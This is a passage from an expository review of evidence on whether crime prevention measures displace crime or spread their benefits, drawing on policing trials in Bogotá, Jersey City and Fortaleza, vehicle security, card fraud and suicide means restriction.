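People who expect displacement can also be too quick to find it. Clarke complains that researchers usually attribute a rise in crime in a comparison area to displacement, but attribute a fall to a general decline without considering diffusion. After police closed a street marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that it had moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that the supposed new market sold heroin, was much smaller, and had none of the old dealers.

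The fake coins on the London Underground were a harder case, since the timing of the £1 fakes did suggest displacement. *Subway Slugs* (Clarke, Cody and Natarajan, 1994) set out what should have happened if offenders had been displaced. While engineers were still modifying the machines, offenders should have taken their 50 pence fakes to stations with unmodified machines. Once all the machines had been changed, the same offenders should have switched to £1 fakes.

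The researchers also asked which offenders were likely to switch. Ordinary passengers and delinquents probably accounted for most of the 50 pence fakes, but they had little reason to start making £1 fakes, which were much harder to produce. But several organised groups seemed to have been taking large sums from machines at particular clusters of stations. These groups had the strongest motive to continue, so they were the obvious suspects until the £1 fakes turned up at other stations.

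The fact that the stations were different is evidence against displacement, but it doesn't rule it out. A group that could make a better fake coin could also have chosen to use it at stations where the staff were not yet looking for them.

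## What happened when ordinary crime was blocked?

Measures that block ordinary crime usually displace some of it, but less than they prevent. Reviewers have repeatedly reached this conclusion since the early 1990s, first by counting studies and later by pooling their results. The largest experiment so far, on nearly 2,000 streets in Bogotá, seems to contradict this conclusion, and economists have used it to challenge the criminologists' consensus.

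### Counting studies

Early reviewers sorted studies by whether the researchers had found displacement. Eck (1993), in *The threat of crime displacement*, covered 33 studies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 30 found either no displacement or too little to cancel out the measure's gains, and three found a substantial amount.

Hesseling searched Dutch and American databases in 1992 and 1993 for publications in which researchers had specifically looked for displacement, and found 55. Six were interview studies, including Bennett and Wright's study of British burglars. The other 49 evaluated measures that seemed to have worked. In 22 of the 55, the researchers found no displacement, and six of those reported diffusion of benefits. The remaining 33 found some displacement. Hesseling wrote that none found complete displacement and that most found rather little.

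This is less solid than it sounds, because Hesseling accepted each author's verdict on whether crime had moved. After a police campaign in Washington, D.C., reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. The researchers concluded that there was no displacement, but the same figures could be read as showing that nearly half the crime had moved. On a Dutch housing estate, thefts from cars fell from 41 to 5 while thefts at another location rose from 47 to 105. If displacement caused that rise, it more than offset the fall. Thirty of the 55 publications relied on a single case study or a simple before-and-after comparison, so they could not separate displacement from other changes in crime.

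In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations selected from more than 200, and two reviewers independently checked each one. They counted each examination for displacement instead of each study, so an evaluation that looked for both burglary in neighbouring streets and a switch to shoplifting counted twice.

| What might change | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
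|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

(The published total is 574, although the rows add up to 572.)

Diffusion appears as common as displacement in the bottom row, which criminologists often cite, only because the row includes the figures for place. In the other 300 examinations, researchers found displacement 28 per cent of the time and diffusion 17 per cent. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about crime moving to nearby places than about offenders changing their target, method, timing or type of crime.

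Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime displaced with the reduction in the treated area in only 13 studies, and only for displacement to other places. Where crime did move, the amount was on average smaller than the reduction.

CREST Research, a British centre for research on security threats, later reviewed studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 studies that tested for displacement, 38 (55 per cent) found some. This is compatible with Guerette and Bowers's lower figure of 26 per cent, because CREST counted studies and they counted examinations, of which a single study can include several. The evaluations they used averaged between five and six examinations each. If every examination had an independent 26 per cent chance of finding displacement, about 80 per cent of the evaluations would find it at least once. Neither percentage is an estimate of the displacement share.

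CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it. That share is probably too high, because researchers who notice no drop in crime nearby may never mention diffusion.

In one of the rarer kinds of displacement in the CREST review, new offenders take over, rather than the same burglar trying the next street. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks for organised criminals or supplying them with information and access cards. Only one of the 69 studies found new offenders taking over, but few researchers have looked for this.

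### Pooling results

Counting the studies that found displacement gives small and large changes equal weight, and it can miss displacement that happens everywhere. Suppose ten studies each evaluate a measure that pushes 15 crimes a year into a buffer area that normally has 150, and a rise must reach about 35 to be distinguished from chance. Each study then has about a one in eight chance of detecting the displacement. A reviewer who counts studies would typically find it in one or two of the ten and call it rare.

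When a reviewer adds the ten studies together, the total rise is 150 crimes. Chance would typically produce a change of about 56, so displacement is now fairly clear. Meta-analysis combines real studies in a similar way, converting each result to a common scale and giving more weight to the precise ones.

In *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011), Kate Bowers and colleagues reviewed studies of police operations at particular places, 16 of which had usable figures. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas. The change in the surrounding buffer areas was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction of diffusion of benefits (less crime) rather than displacement.

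In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), Cody Telep and colleagues tested whether crime had moved beyond the buffers by reviewing studies of areas larger than a hot spot. They found 43 studies, none of them randomised, and could pool the results of 20. Again, crime fell significantly where the measures applied, and there was no significant displacement or diffusion elsewhere.

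Researchers studying the New Deal for Communities, a British programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, could examine an unusually large number of buffer areas around those neighbourhoods. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that crime seemed to have moved into only 2 per cent of the 383 buffers, while 23 per cent showed diffusion of the programme's benefits and the other 75 per cent showed neither.

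These results make it very unlikely that most blocked crime moves to the surrounding streets. But pooling studies can't correct a weakness they all share. For example, if none of them measured internet fraud, a meta-analysis can't show whether offenders switched to it.

### Jersey City

Most of the studies in these reviews were designed to test whether a measure worked, and displacement was an afterthought. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd 2010) describes what seems to be the first study with displacement as a main outcome. The researchers chose two places in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a great deal of drug dealing and violence and the other a centre of street prostitution. Police cracked down on both but not on the neighbouring buffer areas.

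To avoid relying on police records, observers watched the streets in the treated and buffer areas for more than 6,000 periods of 20 minutes. The team also interviewed offenders. Crime and disorder fell in both the treated areas and the buffers.

Drug dealers and prostitutes have a strong and lasting reason to continue, so the hydraulic view would predict a lot of displacement. But they need customers to find them. Offenders told the researchers that starting again somewhere else would take time and effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that competing offenders often control illicit markets and keep outsiders off their territory.

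The study covered only two places, so it can't show how often this happens. Hesseling reports that dealers on two streets in Amsterdam behaved quite differently. They warned each other about undercover officers by radio, moved their business to other places and times, and used disguises and foreign languages to avoid recognition.

### Bogotá

In 2016 the city of Bogotá let researchers decide at random which streets would receive more policing and better services. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,919 street segments with moderate to very high crime, where a segment is the length of street between two junctions. For eight months, police increased their patrols on 756 of these segments from 92 to 169 minutes a day. The city also sent contractors to mend lights and clear rubbish on 201 segments, including 75 with extra patrols.

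The researchers looked for displacement to the roughly 78,000 other street segments within 250 metres of the treated streets. They used streets further away as controls, after checking that crime between 250 and 500 metres away did not differ significantly from crime beyond 500 metres. To see what effects could appear by chance, they simulated the random assignment thousands of times and calculated the apparent effect each time.

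Streets with extra patrols had about 13 per cent less reported crime than control streets, and streets with better services had 18 per cent less, but chance could explain both differences. Nearly all the improvement seemed to come from the streets that received both, where reported crime fell by 57 per cent.

Meanwhile crime seemed to rise nearby. The 2018 revision of the paper estimates a net increase of about 1,000 reported crimes across the city, or 2.6 per cent. Spread over the surrounding streets, this is roughly one extra crime for every 78 street segments in eight months. An ordinary study of hot spots could not detect so small a change. Even in Bogotá the 90 per cent confidence interval included zero, so there may have been no increase.

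The total also combines an estimated rise of 1,384 property offences with a fall of 369 violent ones. Homicides and sexual assaults fell by 86, or 7 per cent, which a later version of the paper reduced to 5 per cent. Chance could explain the fall in violence. If both changes were real, though, many people would accept 16 more thefts and robberies for each homicide or sexual assault prevented, and the displacement would be benign.

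In the final version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) conclude that the two measures did not reduce crime across the city by more than 2 per cent. The treated streets were only a small part of Bogotá. Judging by the averages recorded during the trial, they would have had between about 650 and 1,100 reported crimes without the extra attention, at most about 3 per cent of the city's total. Even a very successful measure could therefore have cut crime across the city by only 1 or 2 per cent unless its benefits spread. The result is evidence against the large diffusion of benefits that many criminologists had come to expect, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit on the treated streets.

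The estimate of 1,000 extra crimes is also hard to explain as displacement, because a crime can be displaced only if it was blocked somewhere else. Blattman and colleagues' main estimate is that the measures prevented no crimes on the treated streets, and their highest estimate is that they prevented about 100. Either the measures blocked far more crime than the researchers could detect, or most of the apparent increase nearby was chance or had some other cause.

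The finding was also statistically borderline. Before the trial, the researchers decided to ignore effects on nearby streets unless a test showed less than a 10 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a difference so large. Some of their tests were almost exactly at that limit, and they acknowledge that slightly different results would have required them to leave displacement out of their main analysis.

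### The economists' case against the consensus

The researchers in Bogotá, mostly economists, had several reasons to distrust the earlier reviews. The typical study of hot spot policing had fewer than 30 treated hot spots, so it could miss an effect on nearby streets of 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, a measure of how much streets ordinarily differ. The Bogotá experiment could detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Earlier researchers had also usually checked only the area within 100 to 150 metres, and they had counted everything from ordinary patrols to raids on drug houses as hot spot policing.

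Blattman and colleagues then looked only at the nine better studies with more than 15 control places. Six reported diffusion and three reported displacement. This leans toward diffusion, as criminologists say, but if the two were equally likely, a result at least this favourable to diffusion would occur about a quarter of the time.

The economists are right that "no significant displacement" often means that the study could not have detected it. Their suggestion that displacement may cancel the benefits of policing in general is weaker. That would require as many crimes to be displaced as prevented, but the pooled results show a clear fall in treated areas with no matching rise nearby. In Bogotá, crime hardly fell in the treated areas, so there was little benefit for displacement to cancel.

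### Fortaleza

A more recent study in another large Latin American city found much bigger effects and no displacement. In *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, Carvalho and Guerra (2025) studied 3,423 police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, in 2012 and 2013. At a typical roadblock, about six officers stopped nearly 100 vehicles over five or six hours. The highway police set up the roadblocks mainly to enforce traffic law, and varied the times and places so that drivers could not predict them.

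Carvalho and Guerra divided the city into 2,562 hexagons, each about an eighth of a square kilometre, and the day into four periods of six hours. They estimate that a roadblock reduced violent crime in its area by 35 per cent. Crime rose by 6 per cent just after the police left but was lower than usual two or three days later, and the two changes cancelled out. They found no sign that crime had moved to areas up to 1.5 kilometres away.

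The police chose each week's sites at a meeting the Friday before, rather than by randomisation. Carvalho and Guerra argue that these choices were close to random and did not follow crime. The estimates would be wrong if commanders tended to avoid or favour places or times that were about to become dangerous.

The roadblocks also probably prevented few crimes. On an average night there was one violent crime for every 78 hexagons. At that rate, a 35 per cent reduction means about one crime prevented for every 220 roadblocks, or 15 in two years. Even if the roadblocks stood in areas ten times as dangerous as average, they would have prevented only about 150 crimes in a city that recorded about 69,000. If all 150 had moved to other streets, the increase there would have been hard to detect.

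### Why do the results differ?

Bogotá's experiment was unusually large, but covering a whole city doesn't seem to explain the displacement there, because studies of other large programmes did not find the same effect. Carvalho and Guerra describe a police strategy in Dallas that began in 2021 and also covered the whole city. In its first year, violent crime fell by 11 per cent in the targeted hot spots, and the researchers found no evidence that it had moved. Telep and colleagues found no significant displacement across larger areas either.

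The number of alternatives nearby is a better explanation. A police beat in Bogotá had 130 street segments on average, and the researchers treated no more than two of them. A thief who noticed the extra patrols had well over 100 familiar streets nearby that were no riskier than before. Blattman and colleagues say an experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints in India had a similar problem, because drivers could take another road. A drug dealer in Jersey City had fewer good alternatives, since an ordinary street nearby has no customers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by comparing displacement from treated streets that have many similar streets nearby with displacement from those that have few.

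Earlier researchers could have missed an effect as small as Bogotá's because their studies had too little statistical power, but that doesn't explain why their results leaned towards diffusion. Chance alone should push results towards displacement as often as towards diffusion.

Blattman and colleagues prefer an explanation based on motive. A thief still wants money after a police officer walks past, but a drunk who doesn't get into a fight tonight has no reason to start one tomorrow. This fits Bogotá, where the mayor's office attributed 81 per cent of homicides in 2015 to fights. A comparison within London also supports it. The operation in Finsbury Park did not move prostitution elsewhere, but a similar one in another part of the city did, and Hesseling reports that the women there were much more committed to prostitution.

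But motive can't be the whole explanation. Carvalho and Guerra call the crimes in Fortaleza "violent", but 95 per cent were robberies, and the researchers in Bogotá counted robbery as property crime. If thieves and robbers generally move when police arrive, they should have moved in Fortaleza too. The dealers in Jersey City also had a lasting motive and mostly stayed where they were. A strong motive probably leads to displacement only when the offender has somewhere suitable to go.

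### Patrols are not locks

Much of the best evidence on displacement comes from policing, because a police chief can send extra officers to a randomly chosen half of a city's hot spots, while few councils would redesign a randomly chosen half of their car parks. But extra patrols leave unlocked doors and dark corners as they were, so they change a street only while the officers are there or offenders think the officers might return.

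Patrols are in one respect a hard test for situational prevention, because a thief can avoid them without any new skill, by waiting or walking round the corner. If displacement is uncommon even when it is this easy, it should be rarer when it is harder. But patrols are also more likely than locks to produce diffusion, because offenders don't know where the police will go next, whereas a burglar can see which door has the new lock. For both reasons, the share of crime displaced by patrols may be a poor guide to the share displaced by locks.

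Thieves at a market in Birmingham, England, were taking purses from people's shopping bags. Police used decoys and hidden observers to catch them, but the researchers Barry Poyner and Barry Webb concluded that this had only moved the thefts. The market then installed better lighting and widened the gaps between stalls, which made it harder to steal from someone in a crowd. Within two years, thefts fell from 112 to 33, with no sign of displacement to nearby markets. This is a single case and other things may have changed, but the thieves had the same motives and alternatives during the police operation as they did after the market changed its layout and lighting.

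The Bogotá study came close to testing the same comparison properly, since mending a street light is a situational measure. However, contractors repaired the lights on 41 of the 47 streets that needed it but cleaned up only 74 of the 123 that needed clearing, and residents hardly noticed the difference. The large fall in crime on streets with both measures suggests that patrols and physical improvements may work better together, though this is based on only 75 streets.

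## Which features of a measure push crime elsewhere?

The thieves at the Birmingham market seem to have moved when the police came but given up when the market rearranged its stalls. In other pairs of cases, governments or companies used much the same measure in two different ways. Comparing them suggests that displacement depends partly on how many targets a measure covers, whether offenders can tell which targets are covered, whether they can predict where the measure will operate, and how long they need to learn to beat it.

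### Some cars or all of them

West Germany required steering column locks on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and gave owners of older ones until the end of June 1962 to fit them. In Britain, manufacturers agreed to fit locks to new cars from 1970, but cars already on the road did not have to have them.

British thieves could tell roughly from a car's age whether it had a lock, and by 1973 only 37 per cent of London's cars had one. Webb reports that new cars fell from 20.9 per cent of the stolen vehicles in the Home Office's sample in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973. Over the same period, the risk to older cars nearly doubled and vehicle thefts nationally rose by 42 per cent.

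The immediate effect in Germany was smaller than people used to think. The Home Office's 1976 study reported that car thefts were 63 per cent lower in 1963 than in 1960, but the German police had counted motorcycles in the earlier figure and not in the later one. Thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20 per cent, and nobody knows how much of that fall was in car thefts. The evidence for a lasting effect is better, because the theft rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles kept falling throughout the 1970s, even though thefts from inside them rose steeply.

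Some German thieves may have turned to mopeds. The rules exempted the slowest ones, and by 1980 mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70 per cent of all motor vehicle thefts. But thieves could also force motorcycle locks more easily, or lift the front wheel and push the machine away, so these thefts might have increased anyway.

Partial coverage can achieve little because a thief may need only a few tries to find an unprotected car. If a share *c* of cars have locks, a thief who tries cars at random has to try 1/(1 − *c*) of them on average to find one without a lock.

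| Cars with locks | Average number of cars a thief must try |
|---|---|
| 37% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 81% | 5 |
| 99% | 100 |

When half of the cars have been fitted with locks, a thief only has to try twice as many cars, on average, to find an unprotected one. The search is even easier if the thief can recognise unprotected cars from across the street.

Electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right key, spread slowly enough to test this. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016) compared England and Wales, Scotland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia, the United States and Canada. Immobilisers took between eight and 14 years to reach half the vehicles in each country. In the five years before that point, thefts fell by a third in England and Wales but rose by 9 per cent in Sweden and Australia. In the five years after it, as coverage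 kept rising, thefts fell everywhere, by between 34 and 46 per cent.

Other crimes were also falling in several of these countries, so immobilisers can't explain the whole fall in vehicle theft. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in England and Wales to immobilisers.

Western Australia subsidised immobilisers for existing cars from 1997, and from 1999 it required anyone buying a used car less than 25 years old to make sure it had one. By 2008 thieves in Australia as a whole still preferred cars that were 15 to 19 years old, while those in Western Australia most often took cars less than five years old. Thefts in the state had fallen by 64 per cent from their peak by 2009, and the country as a whole did not see a similar fall until 2013. However, the state's thefts had arguably begun to fall in 1995, before the scheme started.

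Software can reach existing targets much faster than hardware can. In 2013 Apple added a lock that makes a stolen iPhone hard to use, and within three months it was on almost 80 per cent of iPhones. Recorded thefts from the person in England and Wales rose by 7 per cent in the year before the lock was introduced and fell by 24 per cent in the year after.

### Helmets

Helmet laws make opportunistic motorcycle theft riskier, though that wasn't their purpose. A person who comes across an easy motorcycle to steal seldom has a helmet, and where everyone must wear one, the police can spot a bareheaded thief from a distance.

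West Germany enforced its helmet law progressively between 1980 and 1986, and motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000. Clarke records that car thefts rose by only a few thousand over the same period, while bicycle thefts rose at first and then fell below their earlier level. Even if displacement caused the whole increase in car theft, it offset only a few per cent of the fall in motorcycle theft. Car theft also did not return to its old level, as it might have if earlier thieves had only been stealing mopeds until cars became easier to steal.

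American helmet laws had little effect on motorcycle theft, which Clarke attributes to their being introduced piecemeal and inconsistently. Partial coverage is a bigger problem for helmet laws than for car locks, because a lock still protects the car it is on. If some riders can legally go without a helmet, a thief without one no longer looks suspicious on any motorcycle.

Full coverage was probably not the only reason so few German thieves switched. A bicycle is a poor substitute for someone who wants a fast ride home, and a car takes more knowledge to steal and drive.

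### Hidden and visible trackers

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, a remote signal switches it on so the police can track the car. In the United States, nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so thieves can't avoid those cars.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, while other crimes hardly changed. They estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston and 35 per cent in Newark.

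These effects are surprisingly large for a device that fewer than 2 per cent of cars had after five years in a typical market. The scale of professional theft makes them more plausible. If 2 per cent of cars have a tracker, a workshop that strips 100 stolen cars a year has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one car with a tracker (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and the police can follow the signal to the workshop.

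Morgan and colleagues were more sceptical after checking when car theft began to fall in each state. In four of the ten states with LoJack, theft had peaked before the device arrived. In Miami, theft kept rising for several years after LoJack arrived. Boston is the most convincing case, because car theft began to fall there in 1986, LoJack's first year, while violent crime rose until 1991. LoJack probably helped in some cities, but it doesn't explain the national fall in car theft.

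In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had the LoJack tracking device. Ford bought exclusive use of it and, starting in 2001, fitted it to particular new models in four states, and its dealers advertised it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 a year. But in states without LoJack, thieves took about 22 more cars of the same models each year, or 18 per cent of the reduction. The increase was greatest in the nearest states, where the risk to those models more than doubled.

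Gonzalez-Navarro suggests that thieves were supplying a market for parts. Someone who needs parts for a Ford Windstar can use a Windstar from the next state but not a different car from the same street. Thefts of other models in the LoJack states did not clearly increase, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more. All 119 blocked thefts could have shifted to other models within that range, so 18 per cent is only the share known to have moved to the same models in other states.

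Hidden and visible trackers also give car owners different reasons to buy them. A hidden tracker doesn't make its owner's car less likely to be stolen, so the owner gains only after a theft, when the police usually recover the car quickly and the average loss falls from about $4,000 to $1,000. For an owner with a 2 per cent yearly risk of theft, that is worth $60 a year. But if each tracker prevents a third of a theft a year, it saves other people about $1,300. On these figures the owner receives about 4 per cent of the benefit, which fits Ayres and Levitt's estimate of less than 10 per cent for owners and insurers together. Too few people will therefore buy hidden trackers without a subsidy.

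With a visible tracker, the owner gets the protection and strangers bear the displaced thefts. In Mexico, owners of the protected cars avoided 119 thefts a year, but after subtracting the 22 extra thefts elsewhere, the net gain was only 97. Buyers who considered only their own risk would value the tracker at over a fifth more than it was worth to everyone. (In practice Ford paid for the first year, and it ended the scheme in 2006 to cut costs. Gonzalez-Navarro found that the tracker had not increased the market share of the protected models.)

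Even in Mexico, thieves apparently could not tell which cars still had an active tracker. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service, and only 60 per cent did. Theft was still 44 per cent lower in the second year, compared with 51 per cent in the first. Thieves may not have known that many trackers were no longer in service, or a 60 per cent chance that a tracker was active may have been enough to deter them.

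Secrecy doesn't help every kind of measure. Clarke describes car radios that needed a code to work in another car. Thieves often didn't know which radios had codes, so they kept stealing ones they couldn't use until manufacturers added a blinking light to mark the coded ones. A hidden tracker makes every car riskier to steal, but a thief who takes a useless radio loses only a few minutes, and the owner still loses the radio.

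### Checkpoints that drivers could predict

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints that researchers ran with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Police there had rarely tested drivers for alcohol before 2010. The main phase, in 2011, covered 183 police stations. Each local police chief ranked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations always put their checkpoint on the top-ranked road, on the same day of the week where possible. Others moved it among the three roads on random nights, and a third group had no special checkpoints. The checks ran from seven to ten in the evening, one to three times a week.

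Night-time accidents fell by 35 per cent and deaths by 36 per cent where the checkpoints moved, although the figure for deaths is less certain. Neither fell significantly where the checkpoints stayed on one road. The police caught fewer drunk drivers per night at the fixed checkpoints the more often they checked, but not at the moving ones. The obvious explanation is that drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints by taking another road.

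But the drunk drivers did not simply move to the next best road. At the end of the trial, the police held one extra check on the second-ranked road. Even where all the earlier checks had been on the first road, the police found 32 per cent fewer drunk drivers than in areas with no earlier checkpoints. Drivers who had seen police on the main road seem to have assumed that the second road was risky too.

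To find out where drivers went, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a mathematical model in which drivers gradually learn how likely they are to meet the police on each road. In the model, drunk driving on the third road fell when the fixed checks began but soon recovered, because drivers had thought checks less likely there from the start and those who tried it met no police. This explanation of displacement to side roads is plausible, but it comes from the model, not from a count of drivers.

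Moving the checkpoints may have caused a different kind of displacement. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 per cent where checkpoints moved, and suggests that some people drank earlier in the day. Chance could also explain the rise.

In Banerjee and colleagues' model, whether police should keep moving depended on how much drivers already knew about their habits. For drivers who knew as little as those in Rajasthan did, the best way to use 20 checkpoints was to spread them over 100 days and put 12 on the second and third roads. For drivers who already knew the police's habits well, it was to hold all 20 within 20 days, with 90 per cent on the main road. These drivers would hear about the campaign sooner and would know that there was a real chance of meeting police elsewhere. The police still needed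 a few checks on the other roads, because otherwise drivers would learn that those roads were safe.

### Cards, codes and thieves who learn

Clarke accepts that some measures work only for a limited time because offenders adapt, and advises people to consider this when choosing between cheap and expensive ones. Thieves in Britain and the United States used slide hammers to break early steering locks, and French criminals found they could disable the first chip payment cards by stamping on the chip.

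Later chip cards made fraud in shops much harder. A criminal could make a working duplicate of an older card by copying its magnetic stripe, but a chip produces a new code for each purchase, which a simple copy can't do. The chip offers no protection when somebody types a stolen card number into a website.

Remote fraud now accounts for most card fraud losses in Britain. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026), which draws on data from the banking trade body UK Finance, puts remote fraud losses at £423.5 million in 2025, or 71 per cent of the total. Losses from lost and stolen cards fell in the same year.

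Online shopping would have attracted fraud even if nobody had invented the chip, so not all of this fraud was displaced. Morgan and colleagues use "switching" for changes in offending that a preventive measure did not cause. In the late 1990s, for example, thefts of mobile phones rose as thefts of car stereos fell, probably in part because far more people had begun to carry phones. Some card criminals surely moved online because of chips, but the £423.5 million doesn't show how many, because it includes fraud by people who had never copied a card.

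The evidence of adaptation is clearer for a later measure. Banks began to ask online shoppers for a one-time passcode, usually sent to their phone, when a purchase looked risky. The British consumer organisation Which? says this deterred fraudsters only briefly. Cases of remote card fraud reached a record 3.2 million in 2025, up 13 per cent in a year. NoCash, a website that republished UK Finance's account of the figures, reports that criminals were tricking people into revealing passcodes and using them to add stolen cards to digital wallets.

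The fraudsters have not recovered everything, though. Total card losses in 2025 were 11 per cent below their 2018 peak, although the number of cases was 44 per cent higher, so the average loss per case was about 38 per cent lower. (A case here means a card or account, as UK Finance (2026) explains, so one victim can appear more than once.)

Some criminals now persuade victims to make the payment themselves, which gets round checks on whether the account holder approved it. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), losses from these scams rose by 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2 per cent, to £343.5 million. That is a rise of about £57 million and a fall of about £7 million. Displacement could explain the whole rise only if losses from unauthorised fraud would otherwise have grown considerably.

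Immobilisers have stayed effective much longer than passcodes. Morgan and colleagues judged in 2016 that immobilisers had deterred most car thieves for more than two decades, even though equipment to defeat them was already on sale. One possible reason is that a thief must buy the equipment beforehand, which rules out theft on impulse. A more worrying possibility is that casual thieves had not yet heard of it. Some committed thieves instead stole the keys by breaking into the owner's house or robbing the driver. There were far fewer thefts overall, but the thefts involving stolen keys did more harm.

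Passcodes and immobilisers probably differ partly because fraudsters can practise more easily than car thieves. A fraudster can try the same story on hundreds of people in a week, from another country, and learn from each failure, while a car thief has to be physically present at each attempt. Protecting every car also leaves beginners with nobody to learn from, as may have happened with the German steering locks.

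### Four rules and their exceptions

| Feature | What the cases support | When it may not work |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Protect every target of the same kind, as quickly as possible | Offenders have another kind of target that suits them, such as exempt mopeds |
| Visibility | Hide a measure that covers only some targets | The hidden measure costs the offender little, as with coded radios |
| Predictability | Vary the place and time | Offenders already expect checks elsewhere, so a concentrated campaign may work better |
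| Durability | Choose measures that are hard to practise against, and plan to replace them | Somebody finds an easy way to beat the measure and word spreads |

The rules for coverage and visibility depend on each other. Once every car has a lock, thieves gain nothing from knowing which cars have one, so there is no reason to hide the locks. Secrecy is most useful when a measure covers few targets, but buyers then have the least reason to pay for the measure.

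Only the Rajasthan trial assigned its two versions at random, and the other pairs differ in more than one way. Germany tested its steering locks at a central facility and Britain did not. In 1971, London police moving illegally parked cars found that they could get past many British locks, so better locks may explain part of the German success. The comparison of Mexican and American trackers also involves different criminals, since more than half of Mexican vehicle thefts took place at gunpoint. The cases are better evidence of whether a feature raises or lowers displacement than of how much, and none gives a displacement share that could safely be applied to another crime.

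## Do people with strong motives switch methods?

The evidence about car thieves and drunk drivers may not apply to people with stronger motives. Most suicidal people who lost access to one method seem not to have turned to another, but terrorist groups seem to have carried out more attacks of other kinds once hijacking aircraft became harder.

### When Britain's gas lost its toxicity

In 1963 domestic gas accounted for about 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade the gas industry switched to a non-poisonous supply, for reasons unrelated to suicide. By 1975 gas suicides had almost disappeared, and total suicides had fallen from 5,714 a year to 3,693. Clarke, who studied the case with Pat Mayhew in 1988, estimates that the national suicide rate fell by about 40 per cent.

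These figures give a rough estimate of the share of gas suicides displaced to other methods. Forty per cent of 5,714 is about 2,286 gas suicides a year, but the total fell by only 2,021, so suicides by other methods must have risen by about 265. Even if that whole rise came from people who would otherwise have used gas, the share would be only 12 per cent. It would be higher if suicides by other methods were going to fall anyway, but suicide was increasing in most other European countries at the time.

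Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic, and the timing makes coincidence unlikely. But Kreitman also found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups, so switching may have been more common in those groups than the low average suggests.

A harder objection is that displacement may take years. If nobody treats a person's distress, preventing a suicide today may only postpone it. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, a 2025 review, describes this as substitution over time. Clarke acknowledges that the suicide rate among British men later rose as more of them used other methods.

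His reply is that suicidal urges are often a response to a crisis, such as a bereavement, and may pass as the depression lifts. On this view, the later rise came from more people becoming suicidal, not from people who had been waiting since the gas changed. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* provides some support. Between 1955 and 1980, suicides by methods other than gas closely tracked unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88. This suggests that the rise had a cause other than the change in gas, although any two series that both drift upwards will correlate, and some displacement could have happened in the same years.

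Research on people who survive a suicide attempt is more direct. Whitmer and Woods, in *Analysis of the cost effectiveness of a suicide barrier*, use earlier findings that 12 to 13 per cent of survivors eventually die by suicide. Nearly nine in ten do not, although all had a motive strong enough to make an attempt. Survivors may get treatment that people who never make an attempt do not, so the figure is only a rough guide to what happens after a measure blocks someone.

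Changing the gas seemed to have less effect on total suicide rates in Scotland and the Netherlands. In a 1989 paper, Clarke and Mayhew concluded that an unrelated rise in other suicides had hidden the benefit. They may be right, but this explanation suits their argument. A total that doesn't fall should count as some evidence for displacement, just as a fall counts as evidence against it, unless there is separate evidence that other suicides would have risen anyway.

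### Barriers at well-known sites

Barriers at bridges and other well-known sites are a harder test than the gas supply, because they leave every other site and method available. Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues (2013) pooled nine studies in *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*. Deaths fell by 86 per cent at the protected sites and rose by 44 per cent at sites nearby, for a net fall of 28 per cent. These percentages imply that there were originally about 81 deaths at nearby sites for every 100 at the protected ones. An increase of about 36 deaths nearby would then offset around two-fifths of the 86 fewer deaths at the protected sites.

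Newer evidence is more encouraging. Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, found 17 studies. Where the only measure was to restrict access, they estimated these changes:

| Where or how | Change in suicides | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the protected site | −91% | −96% to −79% |
| Nearby sites of the same type | −1% | −28% to +38% |
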